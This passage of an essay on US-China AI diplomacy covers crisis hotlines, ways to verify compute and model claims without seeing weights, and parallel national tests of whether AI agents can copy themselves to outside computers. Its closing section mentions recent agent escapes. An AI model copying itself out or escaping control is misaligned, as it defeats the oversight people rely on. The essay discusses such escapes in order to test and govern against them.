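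China might also stop answering. It suspended a military hotline with the United States in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed to restore it in November 2023 but used it little afterwards, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. The hotline would not have been available if an accident had happened during those 15 months.

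Military contacts have since improved. A working group on crisis communication met for the first time in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026. But a memorandum on preventing accidents between the two militaries was still unfinished a month later. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) attributes the slow progress to differing views within the American administration.

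Keeping AI in the trade talks may protect discussions of it from the next dispute over Taiwan, but exposes them to disputes over tariffs and chips. The current trade truce runs only until about 10 January 2027. Sun Chenghao, the Tsinghua researcher, told AFP that handling chip exports in separate meetings might improve the atmosphere. I would go further and give the incident channel its own staff, with a written promise from both governments to keep it open when other talks break down. China could break that promise, but it would have to do so openly.

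### Checking claims without seeing the weights

Warnings are useful even if neither side can check everything in them. An agreement to limit training or delay a dangerous model would need more checking, because a government that kept its word could fall behind one that cheated. According to Geopolitechs, Chinese experts fear that joint tests could become a way to spy on Chinese companies, and they would probably consider inspection of a model's weights, code and training data unacceptable. But they also recognise that a promise alone is hard to check.

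Verification is meant to offer a middle ground. Bucknall and colleagues gave verification research low ratings, but these apply to joint work on the tools. Using a tool on a real frontier model could expose more, depending on the method.

| What a country claims | How the other could check | Does it work now? | What it could leak | What the checker must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A data centre is below a certain size | Satellite images and estimates of electricity use | Yes, roughly | Little beyond what satellites already see | That there are no hidden sites |
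| Chips are where their owner says | Time how long each chip takes to answer a known server | In principle; the two countries have no agreement to use it | The location of the chips | The chip's maker and its secret key |
| A model has not changed since an earlier date | Compare digital fingerprints of the weights | Yes | Almost nothing | That the lab fingerprinted the right model |
| A training run followed the declared plan | Repeat random parts of it | Only in research on small models | Weights, data and methods, unless inspectors work in a sealed facility | That no other run took place elsewhere |
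| A model scored below a danger threshold | Send it test questions over a supervised connection | Yes, if the company allows it | Some of the questions, and what the model can do | That the company connected the right model |
| The same claim about a score | Run the model and the test together in sealed hardware | The hardware exists, but rivals have little experience of using it this way | The score | The hardware's maker and whoever has physical access to it |

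The check on size is mostly arithmetic. Suppose China says that a certain data centre has never trained a model with 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the computing threshold in its draft export controls. If the building holds 10,000 chips, and each performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, a run of that size would take

10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (10,000 × 4 × 10<sup>14</sup>) = 2.5 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds,

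or about 290 days. If the data centre opened six months ago, the claim must be true of that building. Outsiders can't count the chips directly, but the power lines and cooling equipment limit how many it could run. The weakness is that a company could split the training among several buildings, or use a computing centre abroad.

Response times can show how far away a chip could be, because no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within four milliseconds, it can be no more than 600 kilometres away, since the signal has to travel both ways, so the chip isn't in Beijing. The chip needs a secret key to prove its identity, or another machine could answer in its place. The Chinese government already suspects American chips of containing hidden vulnerabilities, so it would probably resist any check that depended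 on an American company's hardware.

Digital fingerprints, or hashes, are among the most mature tools. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, changing one number in the file changes the string, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct a model's weights from it. If a lab deposits a model's hash today, it can't pass off a safer model as the old one when inspectors come next year. But a hash shows only whether two files match, not whether the model is dangerous.

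Hashes become more useful when a lab also saves its model at regular points in training. Suppose it divides a run into 1,000 stretches and deposits a hash for each saved copy. Inspectors then choose 100 stretches at random, repeat the training in each, and check whether the result matches the next saved copy. If the lab falsified 20 stretches, the inspectors have about an 88% chance of catching at least one.

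This check takes a lot of computing, since repeating a tenth of the run requires about a tenth of the original amount. Different chips also give slightly different results, so inspectors must allow small discrepancies, which a skilled cheat might exploit. And whoever repeats the training needs the weights and the data. The lab could keep both inside a sealed facility that the two countries built together, but neither country would readily trust the other's engineers with the design.

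Another approach is to use zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a calculation was correct without revealing the numbers that went into it. They work for small models but are still much too slow to verify the training of a frontier model.

Sealed hardware would suit the more modest task of checking a single test score. Some current chips can run a program in a protected area of memory and sign a statement identifying the program. A Chinese institute could load its test, an American lab could load its model, and both would see only the score, so the test questions and model weights would stay private. However, researchers have defeated some protected systems when they had physical access to the machine, and one of the two parties would probably own the building where it is kept. A neutral site would reduce that problem, but the lab would have to move its weights there.

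Current methods can check a few simple facts, such as a data centre's rough size or whether a lab has swapped one model for another, but they can't yet support a treaty limiting what every lab may train. Governments that might want such a treaty in a few years have good reason to fund research on better methods now.

Better tools wouldn't remove every Chinese objection. Geopolitechs reports a fear that Congress or a later president could abandon an agreement, and that Washington would then use China's disclosures as evidence against it. Many Americans doubt China's commitments just as much. A country can limit the risk from an abandoned agreement by choosing checks that disclose little.

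### Testing the same danger separately

The two countries can also study a danger without exchanging tests. An American and a Chinese institute might agree to find out whether AI agents can copy themselves to an outside computer. Each would write its own test, keep the details private and test its own country's models. They would then compare the kinds of test they used, whether any model passed a certain level, and which safeguards helped.

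Separate tests reduce the chance that both institutes miss the same problem, but their scores may not be comparable. If the American test is much harder, a model that fails it might pass the Chinese one.

The American and Chinese institutes could deal with this by first testing the same open-weight models. Suppose each tests five, and the Americans find that three can copy themselves while the Chinese find that only one can. They can then discuss whether the Chinese gave their agents too little time or the Americans made escape too easy, without mentioning any secret model. If they later agree on all five, each has decent evidence that the other knows how to test for this ability.

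Much of this requires no agreement. CAISI already tests Chinese models, and the Shanghai AI Lab has tested American ones with British software. If both published results for the same models and the same danger, outsiders could compare them. Chan told EconoTimes that cooperation might start with limited exchanges of nonsensitive technical information. Results on public models fit that description well.

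The arrangement is lopsided, though. American testers can download most of the leading Chinese models, but Chinese testers can't download Claude. They can use OpenAI's open-weight models, but these are a poor substitute for the company's best. A Chinese institute would have to accept what the Americans told it about the most capable American models. Good results on the shared models would give it reason to trust the American testers' competence, but not their honesty about a model that only they had seen.

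Results about private models are also more sensitive, so the Americans could report only that a model had crossed an agreed level. Tests for agents that escape or copy themselves probably reveal less than tests for biological weapons, so they are a better place to start. The two countries also already have recent escapes to compare.
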